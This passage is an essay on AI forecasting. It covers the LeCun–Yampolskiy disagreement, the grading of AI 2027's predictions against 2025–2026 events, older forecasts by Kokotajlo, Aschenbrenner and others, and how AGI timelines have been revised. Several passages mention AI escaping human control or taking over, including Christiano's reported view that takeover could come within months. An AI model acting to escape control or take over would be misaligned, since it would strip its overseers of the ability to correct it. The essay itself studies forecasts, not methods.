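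The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction is unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun says that people have always found countermeasures to technological breakthroughs, while Yampolskiy assumes that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. Both could be right about the past and still disagree about whether controlling advanced AI is more like filtering spam, where a few failures do little harm, or like running a program that must never fail.

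LeCun also expects AI breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, which would stop anyone from gaining a lasting advantage. His optimism about the control outcome therefore depends partly on a prediction about the route, and he would have less reason for it if one company kept a breakthrough secret for two years.

The subject also affects how sharply people disagree. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, 82 per cent of the pairs on existential risk reached incompatible conclusions, compared with only 37 per cent of the pairs on jobs. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for instance, agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether a few people will get most of the gains, whether the labour market will adjust without help, and how much disruption is acceptable.

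Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts. About three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to infer. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers. If the main finding is right, better measurements of today's AI will settle the dispute only where the two sides' theories predict different measurements.

### Grading AI 2027

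*AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, so people can check the early part of its route. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored each numerical prediction by how fast events had moved relative to the scenario, and put the overall pace in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the scenario's. At that pace, the take-off that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

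They judged that most of the scenario's descriptions were on pace. AI agents that shop or fill in spreadsheets had appeared but were slow to gain users, while agents that write code were already changing programmers' work. Some of these predictions were easy. The AI Futures Project says it was describing existing practice when it wrote that companies would train their models to follow a written list of principles.

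The table gives some of the clearer results, including one from the project's August update.

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85 per cent | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's margin over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
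| China merges its main AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concern computation, which mostly kept pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories before combining them so that computation would not have so much weight. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. The grade for time horizons depends on the baseline. They rose at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 66 per cent of the pace in the project's published graph, which contained an error.

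By July 2026 newer data suggested a pace of about 75 per cent. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. By then it had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the poor result on SWE-bench but also some predictions about computation, so the change didn't necessarily make the scenario look more accurate. The largest error in the August grading was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, at least as measured by the survey the forecasters had chosen.

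A pace below 100 per cent of the scenario's also roughly matches what the forecasters expected. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Their medians had moved later by publication, so most of them would have been surprised if events had kept up with the scenario.

Outsiders reached fairly similar verdicts. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) judged in July 2025 that agents were behind, though this was only about 13 per cent of the way to the scenario's date for self-improving AI. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything predicted for August had happened by the end of September, and treated the one-month delay as minor. But the scenario had been published only in April, so events had taken six months to cover five months of predictions. That is a pace of about 83 per cent, not far from the project's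 own later estimates.

The blog Second Thoughts questioned the very low grade for how much AI was speeding up AI research. Lifland replied that the grade was low mostly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The forecasters therefore hadn't known the starting value of the quantity that matters most for take-off.

Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people to predict that year's developments. Respondents overestimated the SWE-bench score at the end of 2025, predicting 88 per cent when the actual score was 81. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure.

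The scenario's errors about rivals matter to its forecast of whether people keep control of AI. Its more hopeful ending depends on the leading company being far enough ahead to slow down, but real American companies have been much closer together. A forecaster could predict the growth in AI's abilities almost correctly and still misjudge who would be able to stop.

### Older forecasts

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is a more impressive record in one way, because he published it in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT. He foresaw that chatbots would become popular, that models would reason in steps, and that they would use more computation when answering to get better results. He told readers of the AI Futures Project that he had written it almost entirely from intuition.

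He was less accurate on some other points. In his story, AI learns to play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero had already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. Kokotajlo also expected AI propaganda to have a large effect on politics. Second Thoughts notes that one of the *AI 2027* forecasters has since acknowledged that it "hasn't been as effective as feared". The story stops in 2026, before any take-off, so even a perfect score would be little evidence for his view of how take-off ends.

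In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted AGI by 2027 in his essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of his main predictions. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as unresolved, and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open models would fall behind. Like the errors about rivals in *AI 2027*, this error concerns who has powerful AI rather than how powerful it is.

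Some much older forecasts of human-level AI also look good now. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted it for 2029, and he has kept to that date. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of it by 2028. Both reasoned mainly from the brain's computing power. But people remember successful forecasters more readily than unsuccessful ones, so a fair record has to include the many who were wrong. In 1965, for example, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

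### Dates that moved

Forecasters have often changed their dates but still expected the same outcome. The table gives median forecasts where they exist, with the time of each forecast in brackets.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier date | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | Human-level AI | 2010 (1988) | 2040 (1999) |
| Ajeya Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 (2020) | 2040 (2022) |
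| AI researchers in surveys | Machines better at every task | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) |
| Tom Davidson's take-off model | AGI | 2040 (2023) | Late 2020s or early 2030s (newer data) |
| Eli Lifland | AGI | 2031 (April 2025) | 2035 (November 2025) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (December 2025) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 (before November 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |

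No forecaster in the table gave up on the milestone, though Moravec moved his date by thirty years. We would expect this if the milestone were certain to be reached but its date weren't fixed, but also if it were never going to be reached, because a forecaster who misses one date can always choose a later one. The table does show that a date alone deserves little trust.

The forecasters moved their dates in both directions. Lifland moved his later during 2025, partly because he and his colleagues had found mistakes in their model, and then earlier in 2026 as AI progress sped up. His revisions were large compared with the uncertainty he had stated. In December 2025 he gave only about a 10 per cent chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027. Less than a year later, he expected AI to replace human researchers as well during 2027.

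Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, changed his mind a few weeks before Lifland did. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he now thinks AI is more likely to become able to build its own successor in 2027 than in 2028. He cited creative-looking results in mathematics and a new test of research taste, which compared AI with 24 human experts on eight tasks from AI development. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost. The test measured how well AI ran experiments and interpreted the results, but not whether it could choose problems worth studying.

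METR's November report on Anthropic then led many forecasters to revise their estimates at the same time. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Lifland and colleagues inferred a factor of 1.7 from the report and said this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. When they graded the scenario in February, they had found reality well behind its predictions. The February grading covered many quantities and the later comparison only AI's contribution to the speed of research, but the reversal still shows how quickly a judgment about the route can change.

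Forecasters who had disagreed about take-off also moved closer together. According to Zvi, Paul Christiano, who wrote one of the best-known arguments for a slow take-off, now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano has called for a pause. Many of these changes followed the same heavily redacted report, so they aren't independent confirmations of one another.

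Kokotajlo treats the order of events as more predictable than their dates. At the end of 2025 he wrote for the AI Futures Project that he still expected "basically the same sequence of events" as in *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two later and without one company so far ahead. He also allowed a 6 per cent chance that there would be no AGI by 2050.

All the graded predictions concern steps along the way, because AI hasn't yet reached either kind of endpoint. People with rival theories often expect similar early steps. If those who expect a take-off had given a 50 per cent chance to what happened in 2025, and those who expect AI to level off had given it 40 per cent, somebody who had thought the two theories equally likely should raise the chance of a take-off only to 56 per cent. Good grades for 2025 are much better evidence about a forecaster's judgement of the next year or two than about superintelligence.

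A more revealing test could come soon. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent, depending on the forecaster. But their forecasts assume that companies won't deliberately slow down, which Lifland and colleagues want them to do. If companies do slow down and AI hasn't reached the milestone by 2028, the missed date won't show whether the forecast was wrong.
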